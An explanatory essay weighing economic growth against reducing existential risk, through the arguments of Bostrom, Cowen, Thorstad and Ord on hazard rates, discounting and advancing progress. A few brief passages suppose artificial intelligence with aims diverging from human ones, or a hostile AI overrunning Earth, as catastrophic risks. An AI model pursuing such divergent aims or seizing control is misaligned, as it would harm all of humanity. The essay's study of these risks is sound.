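# Economic growth and long-run survival: whether one crowds out the other, and whether future intelligences inherit the choice

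## Growth, survival and how a long-run trajectory is measured

Economic growth is a sustained rise in what a society produces and consumes, usually counted per person. Over the past two centuries most of it has come from new technology, and it has made people richer, healthier and longer-lived. Some of the same technology has also given people the means to destroy themselves. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, and many researchers now add engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People disagree about whether growth makes such a catastrophe more or less likely, partly because they conflate different things.

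Technological progress is an increase in what people know how to do, while growth is an increase in what they produce and consume. A country can grow for years without technological progress by building more factories of a familiar kind, and it can learn to do something new but choose not to do it. In the economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), technology sets the most a society could consume, and the society chooses what fraction of that to consume. If it chooses nine tenths, the remaining tenth goes to safety, either as spending (on pandemic detection, for example) or as output lost by banning a risky process.

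According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of this model because it made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If he is right, a society that consumed less but invented at the same pace would be poorer and hardly any safer.

People also tend to confuse three claims. The first is that growth and survival conflict, which depends on how danger responds to technology and wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it is usually false. The second is that incentives favour growth over safety, which is a claim about firms, governments and voters. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh defends a version of it in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), where he suggests that modern economies produce dangerous capabilities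 more readily than safeguards. He could be right even if growth were protective on balance, since a society may grow safer as it grows richer and still invest too little in safety at every stage. The third is that later minds, human or artificial, will keep today's priorities, and it would need its own evidence even if the other two were settled. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Leigh cites, expects our descendants to arrive at wiser values than ours.

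### A short history

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer simulation of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to argue that growth on existing trends would overshoot what the planet could support and end in collapse. It warned of collapse more than extinction, and it called for population and industrial output to level off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see a similarity between the report and recent calls to pause AI development.

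Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) turned philosophers' attention to extinction and what would be lost if it happened. On the total view, which counts the sum of wellbeing, the loss includes the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On strict person-affecting views, which count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody, extinction is terrible for those alive at the time, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. How much weight survival deserves against growth depends heavily on which of these views one accepts.

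In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed the human-made threat to humanity to technical power growing faster than wisdom. His phrase "time of perils" has become the name of the hypothesis that the danger is high now but will later fall to a very low level if humanity lasts that long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to cover extinction and any other outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential.

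In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. Most of that risk came from artificial intelligence with aims that diverge from human ones (one in ten), followed by engineered pandemics (one in thirty). The estimate covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but retellings tend to leave out collapse, as do the title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) and the Australian Treasury lecture.

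Ord's one in six is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the twenty-first century and count the catastrophes. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note that Ord meant his figures only to indicate the right order of magnitude, and they think it reasonable to see some guesswork in them. They also cite a 2008 survey in which specialists in global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. The closeness of the two figures is weak support for either, since both rest on subjective judgement about technologies that mostly did not exist yet. Thorstad has argued that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Ord has also updated his own view. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that climate risk was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and a better understanding of how strongly the climate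 responds to them, and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Hazard rates and the chance of survival

A probability per century is an awkward thing to reason with, because the danger may change within the century and will not stop at the end of it. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of surviving indefinitely is

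S = exp(−X)

The same formula gives the chance of surviving any shorter stretch if X covers only that stretch. It uses an exponential because chances of survival multiply. To survive two years, humanity has to survive the first and then the second. Cumulative risk can exceed one, so it is not a probability.

If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year for 1,000 years, it adds up to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and humanity's chance of surviving is exp(−1), or about 37%. Over 10,000 years at the same rate, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. If the hazard instead starts at 0.1% a year and declines smoothly, halving every century, it never reaches zero, but its sum over all future time is only about 0.14. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is then exp(−0.14), or about 87%. People living through the first century would have trouble telling which of these worlds they were in, because the chance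 of surviving that century is about 90% with the constant hazard and 93% with the declining one.

A constant hazard, however small, eventually drives the chance of survival to zero. Lasting survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite. A hazard that started at 0.1% a year and halved after one century, again after two more, again after another four, and so on, would approach zero, but its sum would grow without limit. The chance of survival would be about 40% after a million years and 20% after a billion, and it would keep falling.

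Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that anyone who thinks the hazard is high today can hope for a very long future only if we are in a time of perils. This gives no reason to believe that we are. They concede Thorstad's point that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without much defence. They defend it with an existential risk Kuznets curve, on which the hazard rises with technology and later falls as a richer society spends more on safety. Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six over a century, corresponds to a steady hazard of about 0.18% a year. If the hazard stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years.

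Nature alone seems far less dangerous than that. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the survival formula to infer a limit on the natural extinction rate from how long humans have already survived. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years. If the natural extinction rate were one in 870,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. They conclude that the annual rate is probably below one in 870,000, though a one-in-ten event is not rare enough to make this nearly certain. They treat a higher limit, one in 14,000, as nearly certain. It counts only the 200,000 years for which our own species has certainly existed, and rules out a rate only if the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million or less.

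Only survivors can apply this method, which could bias its results. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long a species might need before it could study its own past. In their simplest model, where that ability arises by chance, correcting for survivorship shifts the ceilings by less than a factor of two. A lineage that faced a high extinction rate and survived to do science would typically have reached that point early, and so have a short record. The ceilings fail only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they find implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour appear more than 100,000 years earlier in some parts of Africa than in Europe.

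An annual chance of one in 870,000 amounts to about one in 8,700 over a century, so Ord's one in six is more than a thousand times as large. The comparison is rough, because the natural bound covers only extinction and is based on fossils, while Ord's number is based on judgement. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound ignores how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of a modern civilisation. Still, the gap is wide enough to remain even if the estimates are considerably wrong. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one such war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than 250 times the lower of their ceilings on natural extinction risk. The one in a thousand is their assumption,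 but it would have to be hundreds of times too high for the natural risk to have been greater.

### What a surviving future is worth

Weighing a lower hazard against faster growth also requires a measure of what each achieves. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord proposes plotting the value humanity realises at each moment against time. The curve is humanity's trajectory, and the area under it is the total value of the future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its duration. Ord leaves open whether value consists of wellbeing alone or also includes knowledge, art and the natural world. But value must add up across time, which excludes, for instance, the view that what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. The graph also cannot represent any rights or unbreakable rules that morality may contain.

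Ord counts a year's value the same whenever it falls. Many economic models instead apply pure time preference, which counts wellbeing for less merely because it comes later. Leigh observes in the Australian Treasury lecture that at a rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. (Over 500 years, 5% compounds to a factor of about 39 billion.) Ord sides with most moral philosophers in setting the rate at zero, and cites experiments in which people choosing on behalf of others were roughly indifferent to when a benefit arrived. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that without some discounting, the value of an endless future can be infinite, which makes choices impossible to compare. Ord avoids this by considering only futures of finite length and asking how the answers change as the length increases.

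Discounting money is different, because an extra dollar does less for someone who is already rich. The curvature of utility, written gamma, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises. When consumption rises tenfold, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much if gamma is 1, and a hundredth as much if gamma is 2. So growth in income lifts Ord's curve by less and less. It also reduces the wellbeing a society loses by spending on safety. If gamma is 2, giving up 1% of consumption lowers wellbeing by only a tenth as much once the society is ten times richer.

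Lengthening the future and raising the curve are two ways to add area under it. Suppose today's value is one unit a year, and the future lasts a million years with an average value of ten units a year, for a total of 10 million units. Making that future 1% longer at the same average adds 100,000 units. Ord calls raising every year's value by a fixed amount a gain, and multiplying it by a fixed factor an enhancement. A gain of 0.1 units a year or an enhancement of 1% would also add 100,000 units. If the average value were higher, the enhancement would add more, but the gain would still add 100,000.

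Advancing the curve means shifting it to the left, so that humanity reaches every level sooner. If the end date is fixed, a one-year advance replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level. With a level of about one today and ten at the end, that adds about nine units. However, Ord's argument in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) depends on whether the end date is in fact fixed.

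Lowering the risk of catastrophe behaves like an enhancement. Ord simplifies by treating near-term risk as a single gamble in which catastrophe leaves a future worth approximately nothing. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% then multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. In the million-year example, this increase is worth 100,000 units, about eleven thousand times as much as the one-year advance. Treating the bad outcome as worth zero has little effect on the result, since if a catastrophe left a tenth of the value intact, the benefit of avoiding it would shrink by only a tenth.

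Risk reduction has lasting effects more easily than most gains and enhancements do. A scientific discovery that someone else would have made ten years later raises the curve for ten years, and after that the world is where it would have been anyway. An improvement counts as a true gain or enhancement only if it would never otherwise have happened, and Ord thinks many proposed examples fail that test. Averting extinction passes it more easily, because nobody would have been left to reverse the loss.

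## The argument that lower risk outweighs faster growth

On Ord's measure, if the future lasts a million years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about eleven thousand one-year advances. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had made the same comparison on a far larger scale, and much of the later debate starts from that paper. It opens with a case for hurrying but concludes in favor of safety.

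### The cost of delay

The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom borrows estimates that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations a second out of a single star and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind can be a person, Bostrom gives a lower figure that assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still means a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second. Nobody has built this technology, and Bostrom asks readers to accept only that the numbers are huge.

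Bostrom's other premises are moral. Future lives have to be worth living, their value has to add up across people, and it has to count the same whenever it occurs. Utilitarians who take the total view accept the last two premises. So can someone who also values friendship, character or art, as long as they add these up in the same way. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would survive some discounting of the future, but that can be true only if the discount rate falls toward zero over time. At a constant 0.1% a year, a benefit a million years away shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴³⁴, which is far too large for the number of stars to offset.

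So far this looks like an argument for speed, since settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives. But a delay forfeits only a slice of the future, while an existential catastrophe forfeits nearly all of it. Suppose humanity has a probability p of reaching a settled future that would last T years at a steady level of value. A delay of D years costs p × D years' worth of that value. Raising the probability by an amount Δ gains Δ × T years' worth. The two balance when

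D = ΔT / p

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, Δ is one percentage point and p is close to one, D is 10 million years. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If p is only a half, D doubles, because a delay makes no difference unless humanity survives to have a long future.

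Population size cancels out of this comparison, so it makes no difference whether a second is worth ten trillion lives or three. The result depends on how long the future lasts relative to any delay people could realistically cause, which Bostrom puts at years or decades. A policy that delayed everything by a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about one in a billion. The enormous population does matter when comparing either lower risk or faster growth with another aim, such as curing malaria.

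Bostrom concludes that for a utilitarian, maximising expected utility amounts to minimising existential risk, though he allows that speed matters more to those who care only about people now alive. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers tend to use the phrase in his title for the value that would be lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

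Beckstead's doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), defended the broader conclusion that what matters most in expectation is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. Avoiding extinction is one way to improve that trajectory, and there may be others. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) credits Beckstead with needing somewhat less restrictive assumptions than Bostrom's total utilitarianism. But in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the thesis, Beckstead accepts that relaxing these assumptions significantly would make the far future count for much less and health in poor countries more pressing.

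### How far growth can go

Bostrom's comparison is simplest if a settled future has a steady level of value. An advocate of growth might reply that growth compounds, so a faster-growing civilisation would pull ever further ahead. Holden Karnofsky explains in *This Can't Go On* why this cannot last. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy contains 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms on a high estimate, which treats all its mass as hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could leave the galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

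Energy may run out sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years, assuming the average star resembles the Sun. Faster growth would shorten that time, and an economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for about 250 years at most.

Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving the quality of life without using more material. Karnofsky defended the original argument against this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He had already granted that one can imagine technology supporting several of today's civilisations per atom, but he thought it much more likely that new insights and resources would run out first. Even *This Can Go On Pt 1*, a reply to the argument, accepts that 2% growth for 8,200 years is too much to expect.

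If the economy has a maximum size, faster growth only gets it there sooner in the long run. Suppose the ceiling is 3 × 10⁷⁰ times the economy's present size, or one present-day economy per atom. Permanently raising the growth rate from 2% to 3% would then get the economy there in about 5,500 years instead of 8,200. If the future lasts a billion years, arriving 2,700 years early is worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving to enjoy it by three in a million. The real ceiling is probably far lower, which would make the head start shorter.

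### Cowen's case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with Bostrom that wellbeing should not count for less because it comes later, but he reaches a different conclusion. His book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) defends sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights, which limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth.

Cowen summarises the argument for faster growth in Cato Unbound's *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019). Most policies help some people and harm others, and economists and philosophers have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. He thinks this problem largely disappears when one society is much richer than another, because life in the richer one is better for virtually everyone. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. Anything that makes a society that much richer is therefore worth having, and a slightly higher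 growth rate does so if it lasts. Had the United States grown one percentage point more slowly each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had Mexico's standard of living. Two extra percentage points of growth a year triple income in about 55 years.

Cowen's definition of wealth goes beyond gross domestic product to account for leisure and environmental sustainability. He values wealth partly for the creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces that he thinks come with it. He considers the case for growth stronger for someone who values these things than for a utilitarian, who has only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable.

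The rest of Cowen's argument depends on his refusal to discount future wellbeing. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he makes much the same point as Leigh about discounting at 5% or 7% a year, and adds the case of astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return in the distant future, having hardly aged. He says it would be absurd to take less care of them because their ship was faster. If wellbeing centuries away counts in full, anything that slows growth leaves those later people far worse off. This is why Cowen ranks growth above redistributing income, and wants people to treat that priority as a rule and resist making exceptions.

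Wiblin asked Cowen why he concentrated on raising the growth rate instead of making sure that it never fell to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" covers both, since a society whose growth ends in collapse has failed his test. He added that the two aims usually go together, because poor societies get conquered and a stagnant United States would have less to spend on the science that might protect the world from an asteroid. He cut much of the material on existential risk from earlier drafts of the book because other books had covered it, not because he had changed his mind.

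The condition gives survival considerable weight. In *What Happens When We Risk Civilization Itself* (Cato Unbound, 2019), part of the same exchange, Eli Dourado imagined an action with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation. Taking this gamble once would raise expected wealth by 50%. Taking it ten times in a row would raise expected wealth 58-fold but leave civilisation with about one chance in a thousand of surviving. Dourado expected Cowen to refuse even the first gamble, and asked what rule would justify the refusal. One option is to avoid the worst possible outcome whenever annihilation is at stake and maximise growth otherwise. However, many large undertakings carry some minute chance of contributing to annihilation, so a strict version of this rule would forbid most of what Cowen wants. The alternative is to decide how much growth justifies how much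 risk, which Bostrom's arithmetic does but the word "sustainable" does not.

The philosopher Agnes Callard made a related complaint in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. She argued that because nobody can foresee what will help people a thousand years from now, Cowen's theory mostly recommends carrying on as we are. Cowen denied this, saying that the status quo falls well short of maximising sustainable growth. Callard cited the book's example of averting a nuclear disaster, which concerns survival, as a case where the guidance is clear despite uncertainty.

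Much of the remaining disagreement between Cowen and Bostrom depends on how long the future will be. According to the Foresight Institute's notes on a discussion of *Stubborn Attachments*, existential risk far outweighs growth on extremely long timescales, and Cowen's framework suits people who assume more modest ones. Over a horizon of 500 years rather than a billion, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth a delay of about five years. An economy growing at ordinary rates would also still be far from Karnofsky's ceiling after 500 years. Putting growth first is therefore reasonable on that horizon.

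Wiblin asked Cowen for the expected number of future people, but Cowen based his horizon on the case he thought most likely, about ten billion people at a time lasting for centuries but not for 50,000 years. An expected value also has to include unlikely cases. If there is a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, that chance alone adds ten million years to the expected length of the future. Cowen reasons this way elsewhere in the interview, when he says that even if history had a 37% chance of going backwards, the chance of progress would dominate the calculation. He also admits his fear that improvements may fade and history revert to its old average. Growth would then have no lasting benefits, which is the weakest point of his view.

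### Thorstad's objection

Bostrom's argument depends on a very long future, and Thorstad doubts that people who think the present is very dangerous are justified in expecting one. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he accepts expected-value reasoning and allows the total view of population. But he argues that high existential risk makes reducing that risk less valuable, unless the danger soon passes.

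He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, the same for ever, and v the value of a century that humanity survives. Because chances of survival multiply, the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as a century if r is 20%, and 999 times as much if r is 0.1%.

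Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which adds up to v/r. The value of the action is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whatever the level of risk. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but the future is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. Removing this century's risk altogether would be worth exactly one century, because the risks in later centuries would be unchanged.

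Bostrom's argument looks weaker still if one measures risk reduction in percentage points instead of fractions. A reduction of one point is worth 0.01 × v/r. At a constant risk of 20% a century, that is five years of life at today's level, whereas Bostrom valued it at more than ten million years of a much richer civilisation.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% under several assumptions about growth. If risk is 20% a century and value rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the cut is worth half as much as this century. It is worth 4.5 times as much as this century if value rises with the square of that number, and about 60 times as much if value rises with the cube, which roughly describes a civilisation spreading through space in every direction at a fixed speed. With the same cubic growth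 but a risk of 0.2% a century, the cut would be worth 75 million times as much as this century, so assuming high risk lowers its value far more than assuming faster growth raises it. At 20% a century, humanity's chance of lasting 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the disc of our galaxy, is about one in 10⁹⁷.

Exponential growth would overturn the result. If the value of a century rose by a quarter every hundred years, or about 0.2% a year, the increase would exactly offset a 20% risk per century, and total expected value would grow without limit. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to go on for ever. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. The same limit that applies to Cowen's gains from growth prevents Bostrom's argument from relying on endless exponential growth.

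Making every future century safer helps less than one might expect. If each century carries a 20% risk, cutting that risk by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. But nobody has proposed an action today that would plausibly cut risk by nine tenths permanently.

### Why the reply needs a time of perils

What would restore the very long future is a fall in the danger itself. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to a much lower level s. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

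fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so anything astronomical has to come from the rest. That part multiplies the probability saved now, fr, by the chance of getting through the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future beyond them. Thorstad tabulates the total for a 10% cut, with r at 20%. Some of his results, in multiples of v, are:

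| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The argument requires the period of high risk to be short and the risk afterwards to be very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

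The formula also shows what Bostrom was assuming. If the perils last two centuries and the risk afterwards is one in ten million per century, the safe future has an expected length of a billion years. One percentage point of safety today is then worth 80,000 centuries, or eight million years, which is close to his ten million. The two philosophers agree on the mathematics but disagree about the forecast of future risk.

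Thorstad finds little support for that forecast. Pessimists think the present is dangerous because new technology has made destruction easier, and later technology will presumably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they say too little about how, and considers whether the world might become more united. If the whole world became a single actor, it would care about twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does, but less than seven times as many as China or India, which each have more than 15%. He thinks the pessimist needs an effect many times larger.

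Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, a tiny part of the total risk he estimates. An engineered pathogen or a hostile artificial intelligence that had overrun the Earth could probably reach Mars. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but they are many millennia away. Thorstad takes more seriously the economic argument that richer societies will buy enough safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since developed this argument. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence ends the perils by placing civilisation under a single controller able to manage the risks, because he considers it too large a topic for one paper.

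Even if Thorstad is right that the evidence for a time of perils is thin, Bostrom's argument may need only a small probability of one. Someone who gave the billion-year version one chance in a thousand, and otherwise expected permanent danger, would still value a percentage point of safety at about 8,000 years. To bring that down to a few years, one has to be extremely confident that the danger will not pass, or refuse to let a remote chance of an enormous prize decide the question. Many people do refuse, and philosophers call the willingness to let such chances decide fanaticism. Thorstad raises that worry about infinite prizes, but his main argument does not depend on it.

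A persistent danger does not clearly favor growth either. Thorstad observes that it also makes saving for the future less worthwhile, since people may not survive to benefit, and that helping those who are poor now may be a better use of money. But the danger reduces the value of growth over a few centuries less than it reduces the value of Bostrom's distant settlements. A risk of 20% a century works like a discount rate of only about 0.2% a year, far below the rates that Cowen objects to.

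In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) makes a broader criticism, identifying three common errors in calculating the value of reducing existential risk. He argues that correcting them brings the value well below leading estimates, perhaps low enough to threaten the case for prioritizing risk reduction. A forum summary of the paper describes the problem as leaving out morally important quantities. The risk that remains in later centuries is one such quantity, because leaving it out means assuming that averting a catastrophe today secures a long future.

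Some people who share Bostrom's concern for the long term also criticise his rule. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against making existential risk the sole priority. Doing so would make sense if the likely futures were either extremely good or very poor, with little in between, because almost everything would then depend on avoiding the poor ones. But if humanity could survive and end up with a future anywhere between those extremes, other lasting changes may matter as much as survival does, and Beckstead's concern with the whole trajectory would be a better guide than Bostrom's concern with risk alone.

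## What bringing all progress forward by a year is worth

Bostrom and Cowen disagree about how much it matters to speed up progress, but both count reaching a better future sooner as a gain. In an essay for Forethought, Ord questions whether it is one. He imagines a burst of progress that puts humanity a year ahead in everything, including science, technology, the economy, culture and morals, so that every later stage arrives a year early. Since life has generally been improving, this should make each future year a little better than it would have been. But humanity will end at some point, and Ord argues that the value of the advance depends on whether the end also comes a year early.

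### The same advance with two different endings

Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life rises by one unit a year from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If an asteroid will strike after the tenth year regardless, bringing progress forward by a year makes the yearly values run from 2 to 11, for a total of 65. The total rises by 10 because humanity skips a year worth 1 and gains a year worth 11.

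Now suppose that people who reach level 10 then invent a weapon that kills everyone. Moving progress forward by a year also brings the weapon forward by a year. The yearly levels run from 2 to 10 and then stop, for a total of 54. Each of the first nine years is better by one unit, but the tenth falls from 10 to zero. The net loss equals the value of the skipped year, however steeply quality rises.

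Economists call an end date exogenous if it is fixed from outside and endogenous if it moves with progress. In the Forethought essay, Ord counts the death of the sun, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions as exogenous. He counts nuclear war, using up resources too early and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence as endogenous. He adds that the argument also covers catastrophes that leave people alive. If a permanent global tyranny lies ahead, the value of faster progress depends on whether it would bring that tyranny sooner.

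A permanently faster pace would have larger effects than a one-year advance. If everything, including the end, happened 1% faster forever, a million-year future would be about 9,900 years shorter. If the end date were fixed, the same speed-up would help as long as life at the end was better than the average over the whole period. In a discussion of Ord's chapter on trajectories, MacAskill doubted that anyone today could cause such a speed-up. He argued that value will probably reach a plateau or a limit on how fast it can grow, in which case a faster pace would only mean reaching that point sooner.

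The loss in the moving-end case also depends on the skipped year being worth having. If life today is bad on balance, skipping a year of it is an improvement under Ord's formula. A reply to his essay, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, mentions that technology's record may be strongly negative if animals count, because of factory farming. Someone who believes this and expects progress to end factory farming has a reason to speed progress up.

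People could also disagree about whether a shorter future is worse. Over the nine years people live through, average quality rises from 5.5 to 6, so someone who cares only about how good life is while it lasts would welcome the advance. Ord averages over the original ten years and counts the missing year as zero, which gives 5.4. He accepts that his argument may not hold under some theories of population ethics, but the value of progress would then depend on which theory is right.

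### Why the loss is easy to miss

In a model where the future never ends, moving the curve forward always brings in another, better year from later on. The one-unit gains continue forever, and quality never drops to zero. In the Forethought essay, Ord says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme, which pays each round of investors with money from the next.

Pure time preference obscures the loss by giving later years less weight. At 5% a year, counting from the first year, the nine gains in the moving-end example are worth about 7.5 units and the loss in the tenth year about 6.4. An advance that destroys one unit of value therefore appears to add about one. Someone could defend the advance on these grounds, but they would be favoring people alive now at the expense of those alive at the end. Ord doubts that advocates of progress want this kind of endorsement.

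Ord argues that the historical evidence cannot settle whether faster progress is good. It shows that progress has greatly improved people's lives, but it is compatible with either kind of ending. He declines to say which ending is likelier, and describes himself as an advocate of progress who found a gap in the argument for it. He does not conclude that progress is bad or that standing still would be better. Even if the weapon is inevitable, the path from level 1 to level 10 yields 55 units, and a society that stayed at level 1 would need 55 years to match it.

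Delays have the opposite effect to advances. If a pause also postpones the end, pausing for a year at level 1 adds one unit, while pausing for a year at level 10, just before the weapon, adds ten. It would be best to pause for a while just before the fatal technology, but nobody knows where that point is.

### How likely a fixed end has to be

Nobody knows which kind of ending humanity faces, so the two cases have to be weighed together. Let p be the probability that the end is fixed, v the value of a year now, and w the value of the extra final year that an advance would add if it is. The expected value of a one-year advance is

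p(w − v) − (1 − p)v = pw − v

Bringing progress forward is worthwhile if p, the chance that the end date is fixed, is greater than v/w, the value of a year now divided by the value of a year at the end. If the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, any chance above 10% is enough. Ord gives this example in a note to the essay and considers the argument a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The potential gain grows with the quality of the final years, while the potential loss stays at one year at today's level.

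A fixed end may be hard to reach, though. If the natural extinction rate is below one in 870,000 a year, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate, humanity would probably have to survive its own technology for hundreds of thousands of years before it died out from natural causes. So p is roughly the chance that humanity never destroys itself. People who think the present danger is high, and who share Thorstad's doubts that it will pass, should put that chance very low. But a civilisation that lasted so long might have reached a level thousands of times higher than today's, and then even a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough.

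*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* supports betting on a fixed end for a related reason. A civilisation that survives its own technology has probably spread through space, governed itself well and lasted a long time, so worlds with a fixed end should contain most of the value. But the paper also notes that slowing down looks better if worlds with a moving end are fifteen times as likely and those with a fixed end hold only ten times as much value.

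But the comparison should be between single years rather than the total value of each world, because an advance replaces one present year with one final year, however long the future lasts. At odds of fifteen to one, p is 1/16, so the advance is worthwhile if a final year in a fixed-end world is more than sixteen times as good as a present year.

All of this assumes that faster progress doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, mostly at a high, steady level of value, Ord's figures imply that lowering the chance of surviving near-term dangers by about one in a million would cancel the benefit of a one-year advance.

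Bringing progress forward by a year could compete with improving safety if value grew exponentially until a fixed end date, because the value of every future year would then rise by the same percentage. Ord thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run, and repeats this view in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*.

### Protection, better values and leads that fade

Progress might also lengthen the future, for example by giving humanity the means to deflect asteroids. In the Forethought essay, Ord doubts that this helps much, because natural risks are small and progress seems to have introduced larger ones. However, even a small risk matters if the future is long enough. Suppose natural risk is one in 870,000 a year until some technology removes it entirely. Getting that technology a year early avoids one year of risk, which raises the expected value of the future by about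 one part in 870,000. If the future is a million years long and averages ten times today's level, that is worth about eleven and a half present years, more than enough to make up for the one lost. If the future is only a thousand years long, the gain is about four days. This reply therefore works only if the future is very long, and humanity's own technology may prevent that. Ord adds that this would be an argument for making the future longer, whereas the original argument was about making it better.

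Ord's thought experiment moves moral and political progress forward by the same year as technology, so even if people become wiser as their technology improves, they would be no wiser at any given level of technology. If people at level 10 are not wise enough to avoid building the weapon, reaching level 10 sooner will not change that. Wisdom has to grow faster than technology to make a difference, and Ord accepts that this might mean delaying some kinds of progress.

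Some advocates of growth argue that society is more stable when the economy grows by 3–5% a year. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that the argument supports faster growth when the rate is 2% and perhaps not when it is already 5%. The argument also doesn't settle his main question, because progress might prevent a collapse and still bring the final end closer.

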